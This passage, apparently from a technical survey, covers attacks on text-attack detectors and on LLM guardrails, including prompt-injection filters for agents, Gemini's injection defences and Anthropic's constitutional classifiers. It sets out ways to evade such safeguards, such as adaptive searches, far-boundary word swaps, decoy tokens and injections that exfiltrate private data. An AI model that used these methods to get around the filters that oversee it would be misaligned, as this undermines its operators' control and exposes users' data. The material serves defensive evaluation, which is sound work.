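To adapt CCAT to text, a developer would have to replace the size of the alteration with a measure such as the number of swapped words, and decide how fast the target confidence should fall as that number grows. Chen and colleagues' argument about penalties supports a slow initial fall, with confidence still near its maximum after one near-synonym and much lower after ten. The developer would also have to remove attacked texts whose meaning has changed, or the model would learn to give low confidence to labels that are plainly right.

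## Testing against an attacker who knows about the detector

Most published results for text detectors come from static attacks, in which the attacker ignores the detector. Research on images shows that such results can be misleading. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published image detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). According to Yoo and colleagues, this work showed that an attacker with only partial knowledge of a detector can easily nullify it. *ADDMU* cites a similar case from 2018, in which a detector based on distances between images failed on images that the model misclassified with high confidence. An evaluation therefore has to include an attempt to defeat the detector using everything a real attacker could know about it.

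### How to run an adaptive test on text

From the operator's point of view, an attack succeeds only if it changes the label, passes the detector and keeps the meaning of the text. If $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ the threshold, the conditions are

$$F(x_{adv}) \neq F(x), \qquad s(x_{adv}) \le \tau, \qquad C_i(x, x_{adv}) = 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

This is the earlier definition of an adversarial example with a condition on the detector added. A test can follow these steps:

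1. State what the attacker knows. The minimum should be the detection method and any public models it uses. Anyone can download GPT-2 or the ELECTRA discriminator, so an attacker can run those parts of a detector at home. Stronger attackers can also see the detector's scores, or have the parameters of the whole system.
2. Attack the model and the detector together, and stop only when a text meets all the conditions.
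3. Report the residual error at several levels of effort, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries per text. Count every text that the model originally labelled correctly, including those on which the attack failed.
4. Have people label the texts that got through, without showing them the originals. Leave out any text whose correct label has changed.

For step 2, the tester has to change how the attack chooses words. TextFooler picks the replacement that most lowers the probability $p_y$ of the correct label. The tester can instead pick the replacement with the lowest value of

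$$p_y(x') + \lambda \max\{0,\; s(x') - \tau\},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the detector gets. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.10. One replacement lowers $p_y$ to 0.30 but has a detector score of 0.50, for a total of 0.70. Another lowers $p_y$ only to 0.45 but has a detector score of 0.15, for a total of 0.50. A static attack would choose the first, and the adaptive attack chooses the second. The best $\lambda$ varies from detector to detector, so the tester should try several.

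Wang and colleagues ran something close to an adaptive test when they reran attacks that had to pass their detector. On short movie reviews, BERT-Attack got through less often than the static figures imply. An attacker who knows about the detector can still use the static attack, so the knowledge can't make them weaker, and when an adaptive attack does worse than a static one, the likely cause is a poor search. A tester should therefore run both and count a text as broken if either gets through. If the static attack gets through on 15 texts out of 100 and the adaptive one on 25, with 5 texts in common, the residual error is 35%.

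Step 4 can change the result a lot. In *ADDMU*, TextFooler fools BERT on 95.1% of the SST-2 reviews, and the paper's detector misses 32.9% of those attacks, so the residual error is 31%. But crowdworkers judged that the sentiment had changed in 36% of the missed reviews. Excluding those reviews lowers the residual error to about 20%.

If the residual error stays very low, the tester can use Tramèr's reduction to work out how robust a classifier the result implies. Implausibly high robustness suggests that the attack was too weak.

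### Pushing the text past the boundary

The simplest adaptive attack on text doesn't need access to the detector. The attacker just keeps swapping words after the label flips, until the model is confident in the wrong label and the text is no longer close to the decision boundary. *ADDMU* calls the results far-boundary examples and requires

$$p\big(y = F(x_{adv}) \mid x_{adv}\big) \ge 0.9$$

for most tasks. For textual entailment the limit is 0.7. These values give attacked texts about the same average confidence as clean ones.

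In one of the paper's examples, an American football fan comments that the Steelers "still rock" with six championship rings. An ordinary attack changed "rock" to "trembles", and the model chose a wrong label with 57% confidence. Also changing "still" to "again" raised its confidence to 95%.

Yoo and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on long IMDB movie reviews, with the same 90% limit. The table lists each detector's AUC, first for ordinary attacks and then for the stronger ones.

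| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.9% → 79.0% | 78.4% → 84.4% | 71.7% → 73.7% | 76.1% → 81.7% |
| FGWS | 87.1% → 87.9% | 88.0% → 90.5% | 90.8% → 92.2% | 93.6% → 95.3% |
| Plain Gaussian | 94.5% → 93.0% | 94.0% → 90.4% | 92.4% → 90.7% | 93.3% → 90.1% |
| RDE | 97.7% → 94.7% | 98.6% → 92.9% | 95.2% → 92.4% | 97.2% → 92.0% |

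RDE, a density detector, loses about 3 points on BERT and more than 5 on RoBERTa. Perplexity and FGWS improve, probably because the attacker has to swap more words, which leaves more odd or rare ones in the text. FGWS does better than RDE against the stronger PWWS attack on RoBERTa.

To win back some of the loss, Yoo and colleagues propose RDE+, which adjusts the victim model itself. It takes 80 attacked texts that the detector has already caught and changes the model's parameters to maximise the entropy of its predictions on them:

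$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is highest when the model gives every label the same probability, so the training moves attacked texts back towards the boundary and away from the clusters of clean text. Five small updates, each on 16 texts, recover 28% to 64% of the lost AUC. RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text hardly changes (95.1% before, 95.2% after).

The 80 texts come from ordinary attacks, so the operator doesn't need examples of the stronger attack. However, Yoo and colleagues don't mention rerunning the stronger attack on the adjusted model, as a real attacker would. Until someone does, the recovery may only show that texts made to attack the original model work less well on the adjusted one.

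### Why the same attack looks worse in *ADDMU*

*ADDMU* describes the problem as more severe than Yoo and colleagues reported. Against TextFooler on short SST-2 reviews, RDE's F1 score fell from 72.8% to 45.0% and its AUC from 86.5% to 81.5%. But the two papers report similar losses of AUC. Across the four datasets in *ADDMU*, far-boundary TextFooler attacks lowered RDE's AUC by 1.4 to 6.9 points.

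The papers' results look so different mainly because *ADDMU* also reports results at a fixed 10% false positive rate (FPR), while Yoo and colleagues give only the AUC for their stronger attack. At a 10% FPR, RDE caught 62.9% of ordinary attacks on SST-2 but only 31.9% of far-boundary ones. On Yelp, its detection rate fell from 72.0% to 31.5%. Much of this drop doesn't show in the AUC because the AUC also covers FPRs too high for an operator to accept, and at those rates RDE still catches most far-boundary attacks.

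The next table gives the residual error for TextFooler on BERT at a 10% FPR, calculated from the detection rates and the attack's success rate. Multiplying is valid because both rates come from the same attack on the same model.

| Detector | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, far-boundary | AG News, ordinary | AG News, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| Perplexity | 65% | 55% | 19% | 13% |
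| FGWS | 35% | 36% | 14% | 12% |
| Low confidence | 34% | 65% | 4% | 14% |
| RDE | 35% | 65% | 3% | 22% |
| ADDMU | 31% | 36% | 1% | 2% |

On AG News, RDE lets through far fewer ordinary attacks than perplexity does, but more far-boundary ones. The far-boundary version of TextFooler needed only 4% to 19% more queries on average, depending on the dataset, and succeeded almost as often as the ordinary version. The success rate fell more for BAE, which has stricter limits on its replacements. Its far-boundary version succeeded 52.2% of the time on SST-2, down from 58.9%, and 9.7% of the time on AG News, down from 14.3%.

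ADDMU detects these texts much better because it measures how much the prediction changes under dropout and masking, and even a confident prediction can be sensitive to both. Averaging RDE's score over randomly masked copies of a text helps for the same reason. It raised RDE's detection rate on far-boundary TextFooler texts from 71.9% to 90.8% on AG News and from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp, but only from 31.9% to 36.6% on SST-2, and it made RDE worse on textual entailment. ADDMU is still weaker against some far-boundary attacks. Its detection rate for BAE attacks on AG News fell from 96.4% to 83.7% when the attacker pushed the texts well past the boundary.

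The far-boundary attack exploits a weakness of other detectors, so ADDMU's good results don't show that it could withstand an attack designed for it. An attacker could put ADDMU's score into the search described above. Each candidate text would then take about 110 extra model runs, and an attack on one SST-2 review would take about 12,000. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for BERT on news items, those runs would take under a minute on one graphics card. The score varies from run to run, which would make the search noisier, but an attacker could average several runs.

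Robust training also protects less well against far-boundary attacks when the model trains only on ordinary ones. *ADDMU* reports that far-boundary TextFooler attacks succeeded on 88.7% of SST-2 reviews against a BERT model without robust training. Training on ordinary attacked texts lowered this to 82.3%, while training on far-boundary texts lowered it to 77.1%. A developer who trains a model against attacks should include both kinds.

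### Was RDE worse than random?

*ADDMU* also states that RDE does worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples, because its F1 score of 45.0% is below 50%. That comparison is wrong. A detector that flags texts by tossing a coin gets an F1 of 50% on a balanced test set, but it also flags half of the clean texts. RDE's score comes from a threshold at which it flags 10% of them. A random detector with the same FPR would catch 10% of the attacks, and its F1 would be

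$$\frac{2 \times 0.10}{1 + 0.10 + 0.10} = 16.7\%.$$

RDE catches 31.9%, about three times as many. A detector that flags every text would have an F1 of 66.7%, so by the 50% standard it would rank above both the coin and RDE.

Some results in *ADDMU* are at chance level. For textual entailment, the confidence check caught 10.2% of far-boundary texts from a misspelling attack at a 10% false positive rate. On ordinary attacks, RDE's F1 of 15.6% with a BiLSTM as the victim model is also slightly below the score for random guessing.

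RDE does better than chance on short reviews, but that doesn't make it useful. If 1% of 10,000 reviews were far-boundary attacks, RDE would flag 32 of the 100 attacks and 990 of the 9,900 clean reviews, so its precision would be about 3%.

### Do stronger attacks read worse?

Readers or a grammar checker could catch what the detector misses if pushing past the boundary made texts obviously clumsy, and Yoo and colleagues think it largely does. They ran a still stronger attack, apparently until the model's confidence in the wrong label exceeded 99%, and found more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the original. They conclude that human inspectors, or methods that don't use the model's features, could detect attacks that fully evade RDE.

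*ADDMU* reports that far-boundary attacks produce texts of almost the same quality as ordinary attacks. Crowdworkers rated how well 50 texts from each of three attacks kept their original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average on SST-2 was 3.96 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones, and on Yelp it was 4.11 and 4.08. An automatic grammar check also found little difference.

The two findings are compatible because the attacks stop at different confidence levels. *ADDMU* tested texts at 90%, and Yoo and colleagues saw the damage at a higher level. For an operator, the 90% result matters more because that attack already halved RDE's detection rate on SST-2. The human ratings are also better evidence on readability than automatic scores, though 150 texts per dataset are too few to rule out a small decline.

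The 99% attack also doesn't show that a text must become clumsy to evade RDE completely. Yoo and colleagues used it to approximate an attacker with full access, who they thought could easily evade RDE by attacking its score directly. Such an attacker would only need to get the score past the threshold, which might take fewer changes than making the model almost certain.

A high average rating for preserved meaning can also hide serious changes. In one far-boundary news item, a company plans to invest over the next five "decades" instead of five years. The topic is the same, so the label should stay the same, but the item now misinforms the reader. In a sentiment task, an attack that aims for high confidence may favor words that actually change the sentiment, because those move the model's output furthest. Testers should therefore also have people relabel far-boundary texts, rather than rely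 on similarity ratings.

### RTD-Guard and sharpness

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard, the 2026 detector that masks suspicious words, on the static texts from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. They assume the attacker queries only the victim model, and they say the method works partly because attacks stop just beyond the decision boundary.

Pushing a text further past the decision boundary might not be enough to evade RTD-Guard, which masks five tokens and uses the squared change in confidence as its score. If those tokens include every word the attack depends on, a more confident wrong label raises the score. A fall in confidence from 54% to 4% scores 0.25, and a fall from 95% to 4% scores 0.83, both above the threshold of 0.09.

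An attacker who swaps more than five important words is more likely to evade the detector. If masking five of them lowers the wrong label's confidence only from 95% to 70%, the score is 0.06 and the text passes. The attacker could also run the public discriminator while searching for replacements and choose only those it classifies as original.

A third option is for the attacker to add decoys, a few strange but harmless tokens for RTD-Guard to mask instead of the swapped words. One of Zhu and colleagues' examples suggests this could work. In a news item about a Russian orphan, the discriminator used two of its five masks on the "#" and ";" left over from a badly formatted apostrophe. It still masked enough of the swapped words to restore the label, but five such leftovers might have protected the attack. RTD-Guard can't be relied on against a determined attacker until someone has tested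 it against these methods.

Sharpness, Zheng and colleagues' detector, is more likely to be weakened by an ordinary far-boundary attack, because the loss is almost flat where the model is nearly certain. The drop in the confidence check's detection rate on SST-2, from 64.0% to 31.2%, is a rough guide to the effect. Sharpness might do better, since the loss can still rise steeply close to a confident prediction. But an attacker with access to the gradients could search for texts where it rises gently.

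### Making harmless text look like an attack

An attacker can also try to cause false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) alters texts so that the detector flags them while the classifier still labels them correctly. The goal is to make people stop trusting the detector. For example, a spammer might repeatedly trigger the detector with harmless messages until the company switches it off, then return to ordinary attacks.

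The attack assumes that the classifier and the detector both return confidence scores, and it works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and find the one whose removal most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
2. Insert a blank next to that word and have BERT suggest words to fill it.
3. Try the suggestions in order, and accept the first that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label.
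4. If no suggestion works, keep the one that raises the detector's score most, and go on to the next most important word.

Because the attack adds words and leaves the existing ones in place, the result usually reads well. One review praised a film for achieving sweetness "largely without stickiness". Changing this to "largely without any stickiness" made a detector flag the review.

Rusert tested three detectors. WDR removes each word in turn, and FGWS replaces rare words with common ones. UAPAD (2023) adds one fixed disturbance to every text's word vectors and flags the text if the label changes. On average across four datasets, the attack lowered the share of texts that the detectors correctly passed by 39 percentage points for WDR and UAPAD and by 62 for FGWS. The table gives these results as the share of texts flagged before and after the attack, averaged over three classifiers per dataset.

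| Detector | AG News | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 13% → 39% | 14% → 34% | 34% → 88% | 37% → 92% |
| FGWS | 17% → 65% | 11% → 82% | 16% → 86% | 26% → 85% |
| UAPAD | 13% → 58% | 23% → 44% | 25% → 74% | 33% → 74% |

The paper also lists "false positive rates", but most of these are the drops in accuracy, so they understate how many texts the detectors flagged. For FGWS with one AG News classifier, the listed rate is 50.4%, but the detector flagged 68.5% of the altered texts.

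Some of the detectors already performed poorly. WDR flagged about a third of the unaltered short reviews, too many for practical use. One of the SST-2 classifiers was right only 55.7% of the time, little better than guessing, so detectors that rely on its responses had little useful information. The IMDB result for FGWS is more convincing, since its false positive rate rose from 11% to 82%.

Classifier accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on average under the attack, because the search rejects any word that would cause a wrong label. A moderator would therefore think that the classifier is reliable and the detector is broken.

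### What false alarms do to reviewers and honest users

Rusert had three people judge 120 texts, given the classifier's label and the detector's verdict. By majority vote, they agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts attacked with PWWS and 41% of RedHerring texts. This shows that people often overrule the detector's alarms on RedHerring texts, but it doesn't show that they come to distrust the detector over time, which is the attack's aim. The percentages are rough because there were only 40 texts of each kind.

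The extra work is easier to estimate. In the earlier example with 10,000 posts, moderators read 1,087 flagged posts to find 97 attacks. If someone adds 1,000 harmless posts and the detector flags 685 of them, as FGWS did in the AG News case above, moderators have to read 1,772 posts, of which only 5% are attacks. An operator might respond by raising the threshold, which would let more real attacks through.

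Discarding every flagged text would spare moderators from reviewing it, but Rusert rejects this option because false positives would frustrate users. Discarding does defeat the spammer's simplest plan, since only the spammer's own posts disappear, but it creates a new risk wherever an attacker can influence what honest people write. A company could offer its customers a template for reviews of a rival, containing a phrase that triggers the detector, and the survey firm would then discard honest opinions. RedHerring often needs just one common word to trigger the detector, so some honest writers will also trigger it by accident.

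Training the WDR detector on RedHerring texts helped only a little. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the share of new RedHerring texts that it correctly passed rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with one classifier and from 2.8% to 11.6% with another.

According to Rusert, a better defence is to check the classifier's confidence whenever the detector flags a text, and to ignore the flag if the confidence is above a limit $C$. Ordinary attacks tend to leave the classifier unsure, while RedHerring is designed not to disturb it. With $C$ at 0.9 on AG News, the share of RedHerring texts that FGWS correctly passed rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of PWWS attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The results for WDR were similar but slightly weaker. Rusert reports this test only for AG News, where classifiers tend to be confident about clean text.

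The confidence check has a serious flaw, which follows from the far-boundary results although Rusert didn't test it. With the check, the system flags a text only if the detector flags it and the classifier's confidence is at most 90%. An attacker who keeps swapping words until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label will therefore pass, however good the detector is. On AG News, TextFooler can do this for about 77% of the items that BERT labels correctly. With ADDMU alone, the attack would succeed on only 2% of those items, but adding the confidence check would raise that to about 77% again.

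An attacker could also adapt RedHerring by choosing words that lower the classifier's confidence below 90% without changing the label. Two of the five examples in the paper already have confidences of 58% and 83%, so the check would leave their flags in place.

An operator who faces both kinds of attacker should therefore not let high confidence cancel a flag. It's safer to hide the detector's scores from users, which makes RedHerring's search harder, and to limit how many flagged posts from one account reach the moderators. The operator can also occasionally add known attacks to the incoming posts. If the detector still catches them at its usual rate, a sudden rise in false alarms is a reason to look for an attacker before switching the detector off.

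## Filters on large language models

The attacks described so far aim to change a classifier's label, whereas attacks on a large language model aim to make it write or do something its operator would not allow. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. A jailbreak is a request that a user words so that the model answers it despite being trained to refuse.

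These attacks have no original text whose meaning the attacker must preserve, so limits on word swaps and sentence similarity no longer apply. The operator also has more places to put a detector, which is usually called a filter or guardrail in this field. It can check the input, the model's answer, or both. Discarding can mean refusing the request, stopping an answer partway through, or removing a passage before the model reads it.

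Discarding a jailbreak prompt is largely the same as answering it correctly, because the correct answer is a refusal. The two still differ for prompt injections. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction, a filter that blocks the whole email leaves them without a summary, while a robust model ignores the instruction and writes one.

A filter is itself a text classifier, with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", so attackers can target it like any other victim model.

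### Removing instructions from what an agent reads

Prompt injections are most dangerous for agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a filter called CAD (context-aware detection) that removes suspicious sentences and passes the rest of the document to the agent.

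Whether a sentence is suspicious depends on what the user asked for. "Forward the invoice to this address" is normal if the user wants help with invoices, but not if they asked for a summary of hotel reviews. CAD therefore describes each sentence $s_j$ in a document $s$ with two vectors:

$$x_j = \big[\;\phi(s_j),\;\; \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})\;\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is an encoder that turns text into 1,024 numbers, $q$ is the user's request, and $s_{-j}$ is the document without sentence $j$. The first vector represents the sentence alone. The second measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and document together. A small neural network uses both vectors to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious, and CAD removes the sentence if that probability is above 0.5. The method resembles WDR, which removes one word at a time, but it uses the encoder's output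 instead of the victim model's. Checking a document with $n$ sentences takes $2n+1$ runs of the encoder and none of the agent.

Liu and colleagues also trained the filter adversarially. In one version, they shifted the vectors of malicious sentences in the direction that raised the loss, as in embedding training for BERT. In the other, a language model rewrote each malicious instruction in seven styles. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how much weight the altered examples get. Both versions gave similar results, though agents were slightly more useful when the filter was trained on rewrites.

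Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the agent in the main tests, without training it further. In the adaptive attack, another language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using the results of earlier attempts against the defended agent. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are sets of agent tasks, and AgentDyn's are longer and more complex. PIGuard is another filter, and Progent restricts what the agent's tools may do.

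| Protection | AgentDojo, tasks done without attack | AgentDojo, static attack succeeds | AgentDojo, adaptive attack succeeds | AgentDyn, tasks done without attack | AgentDyn, adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Progent | 62.0% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
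| CAD, rewrites, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| CAD, rewrites, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

PIGuard and CAD both stop every static attack on AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks succeed more than three times as often against PIGuard as against CAD. CAD and Progent do about equally well against adaptive attacks on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but the agent completes far more AgentDyn tasks with CAD. CAD may do well on AgentDojo partly because its training data came from a language model that had seen examples from the same three groups of tasks.

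Adversarial training at $\alpha = 0.05$ eliminates successful attacks on AgentDojo, but the agent's task completion rate falls by 16 percentage points, and the agent becomes almost useless on AgentDyn. The best setting depends on the type of task. Adversarial training makes the agent only a little less useful on banking and Slack tasks, but much less useful on GitHub tasks, where the gain in security is small.

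Smaller differences on AgentDyn may be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of unattacked tasks that the agent completed fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. A higher threshold removes fewer sentences, so it should not make the agent less useful. Judging by the percentages, each of the three groups has only about 20 tasks, so chance results on a few tasks could produce this gap.

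The adaptive attack also looks weak, because it succeeded less often than the static attack against the unprotected agent, even though an attacker who can adapt could always send the static version. A more thorough search might get past CAD more than 8% of the time.

CAD adds almost no delay, and an operator can put it in front of any agent. Its main drawback is that it removes whole sentences, so it also discards useful information in the same sentence as an instruction.

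### Filtering and fine-tuning in Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests both filters and robust training on Google's own models. In the main scenarios, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation, and the attacker's text is an instruction to send out private information, such as the user's passport number. The attack counts as a success only if the model calls the right function with the right information. The attacker doesn't know that information or the earlier conversation, so one text has to work across many conversations. The tests left out the other safeguards in Google's products.

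They first put four filters on Gemini 2.0, which had no special training against injections:

- A perplexity filter checks the retrieved text.
- In self-reflection, Gemini itself judges whether the retrieved text and its own response amount to a successful attack.
- A separate model compares the response with the retrieved text, to see whether Gemini is following instructions from it.
- Another separate model compares the response with the user's request. It never sees the retrieved text, so an injection can influence it only through Gemini's response.

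These filters gave only moderate protection, even against static attacks. With the perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Paraphrasing the retrieved text, similar to the back translation that Wang and colleagues tried on classifiers, also helped only slightly.

Shi and colleagues then let three automated attacks adapt to each of eight defences (the four filters and four changes to the prompt). In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one. In the other eight it did worse, probably because the defence gave the attack's search confusing feedback without being robust.

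Gemini 2.5 received adversarial fine-tuning, which worked like this:

1. The developers generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information.
2. They ran automated attacks and collected thousands of injections that succeeded.
3. For each one, they generated a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt. They then used the filter that compares responses with the user's request to remove any response that still obeyed the attacker.
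4. They trained the model on the remaining responses, and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

Injections made against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Attacks adapted to Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often. Averaged over three attacks and two scenarios, the success rate fell by 47 percentage points from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5, but a real attacker would choose the best of the three. The highest success rate among the three fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email, which was in the training data, but only from 100% to 94.6% for calendar invitations, which were not.

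Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability from robust training and noted that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard result shows that a robustly trained model can be competitive, but not how the same model would have scored without the training. They also found that being more capable didn't make the model safe, and that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

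Adding a protection outside the model helped far more in the calendar scenario. Following the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal private information lowered the strongest attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, so fine-tuning contributed only 4.6 points once the warning was in place. The warning is an instruction, not a filter, and it would hinder a user who wants the model to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning and the filters work better in this simple test, which has only one harmful action, than they would against more complex attacks.

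Other defences have shown the same gap between static and adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Classifiers around a chat model

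The AI company Anthropic uses filters against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in such a field and could let a non-expert get help throughout a long process. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of these filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content that are permitted and forbidden. For chemical weapons, for example, listing common medicines is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model writes questions and answers for each category, then translates and paraphrases them and rewrites them in the form of known jailbreaks. Two classifiers are trained on this material and on a collection of harmless texts. These filters are therefore trained adversarially,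 even though the chat model has only its usual training to refuse.

One classifier checks the request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate goes above a threshold, generation stops. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a final check.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to \$15,000. The participants could adapt to the system and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their reports contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. However, the prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

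A newer version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. However, the jailbreak attempts came from an automated test set, not from people attacking the new version. The strong evidence of resistance to adaptive attackers therefore comes from a different system than the one that added few refusals for real users.

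Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested later versions with people who could adapt. They replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper first stage that decides which exchanges need the full check. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ reaches the second, then

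$$\text{average cost} = c_1 + f c_2.$$

In one version, the first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed 10% of traffic to it. Average compute was therefore $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of what running the second stage on everything would require, and the first stage accounted for most of it.

The final version uses a linear probe as the first stage. A chat model computes many numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all its layers would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

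Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with harmless text, and a probe that has to call every token harmful would learn the wrong thing. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and give each averaged score $\bar{z}_t$ a weight in the loss:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

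If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the last gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless beginning low without penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on any position that the probe wrongly scores high.

When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cunningham and colleagues describe no adversarial training of that model.

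In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
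| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version needs far less computation than the system in the first row. If the first-row system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues' system did, the final version would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the first-row system, though of the same design, is newer than theirs.

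The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.073% in the table is a fairer comparison. The final version also refuses more often than the two systems just before it. Its rate is still very low next to the 10% false positive rate common in tests of text detectors, but most refusals could be mistakes if attacks are rare. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get forbidden help, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

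The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving. Only one jailbreak was found, but a result at least this good would have about a 15% chance of occurring even if the final version were as easy to break as the first. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and prizes changed between some of the tests. The strongest evidence for the gain is that people spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Outside the prize programme, however, experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, so a prize programme can miss jailbreaks that a more determined attacker would find.

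### When several layers help

Cunningham and colleagues attribute part of the probe's value to the fact that its scores agree less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agree with each other. If two filters miss different attacks, using both should stop more. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. Suppose that attacks succeed against two safeguards at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same inputs, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Both fail with probability

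$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2, \qquad \text{where } \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

If two safeguards each fail on 20% of attacks, both fail on 4% when their failures are independent, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. The residual-error formula gives the same results when the second safeguard's miss rate is adjusted for the correlation.

The formula requires both safeguards to receive the same inputs, but an adaptive attacker writes a new prompt for each one. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked several combinations directly. They tested seven safeguards on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7B, without training either model further. The safeguards included a filter similar to a perplexity filter, two probes, and an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks requests and answers. They used automated attacks that drew on knowledge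 of each safeguard to try to make the models comply with 100 harmful requests.

On Vicuna, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. Only the guard model reduced this rate substantially, to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. One probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in plain form but none of the prompts from the adaptive attack.

For pairs of safeguards without the guard model, the correlations between the requests that got past each safeguard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations do not by themselves show that the safeguards share the same weaknesses, because some requests are easier to get answered than others even without a safeguard. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and these differences between requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation between the pairs.

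All seven safeguards together let through 2% of attacks, hardly better than the guard model alone. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked did better than its stronger member alone.

They also predicted how often attacks would get past each combination, using the share of requests that had got past every member in separate tests. For the six safeguards, the prediction was 47% and the measured rate was 57%. They conclude that separate tests make a combination look too strong, and attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. However, chance in the attack could explain much of it, because requiring success in several separate runs lowers the figure even when the safeguards do nothing. With a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, two attacks on the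 unprotected model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The predictions for the four pairs of safeguards were 59% to 67%. The prediction is still a bad guide for an operator, but the gap doesn't show that the safeguards weaken one another.

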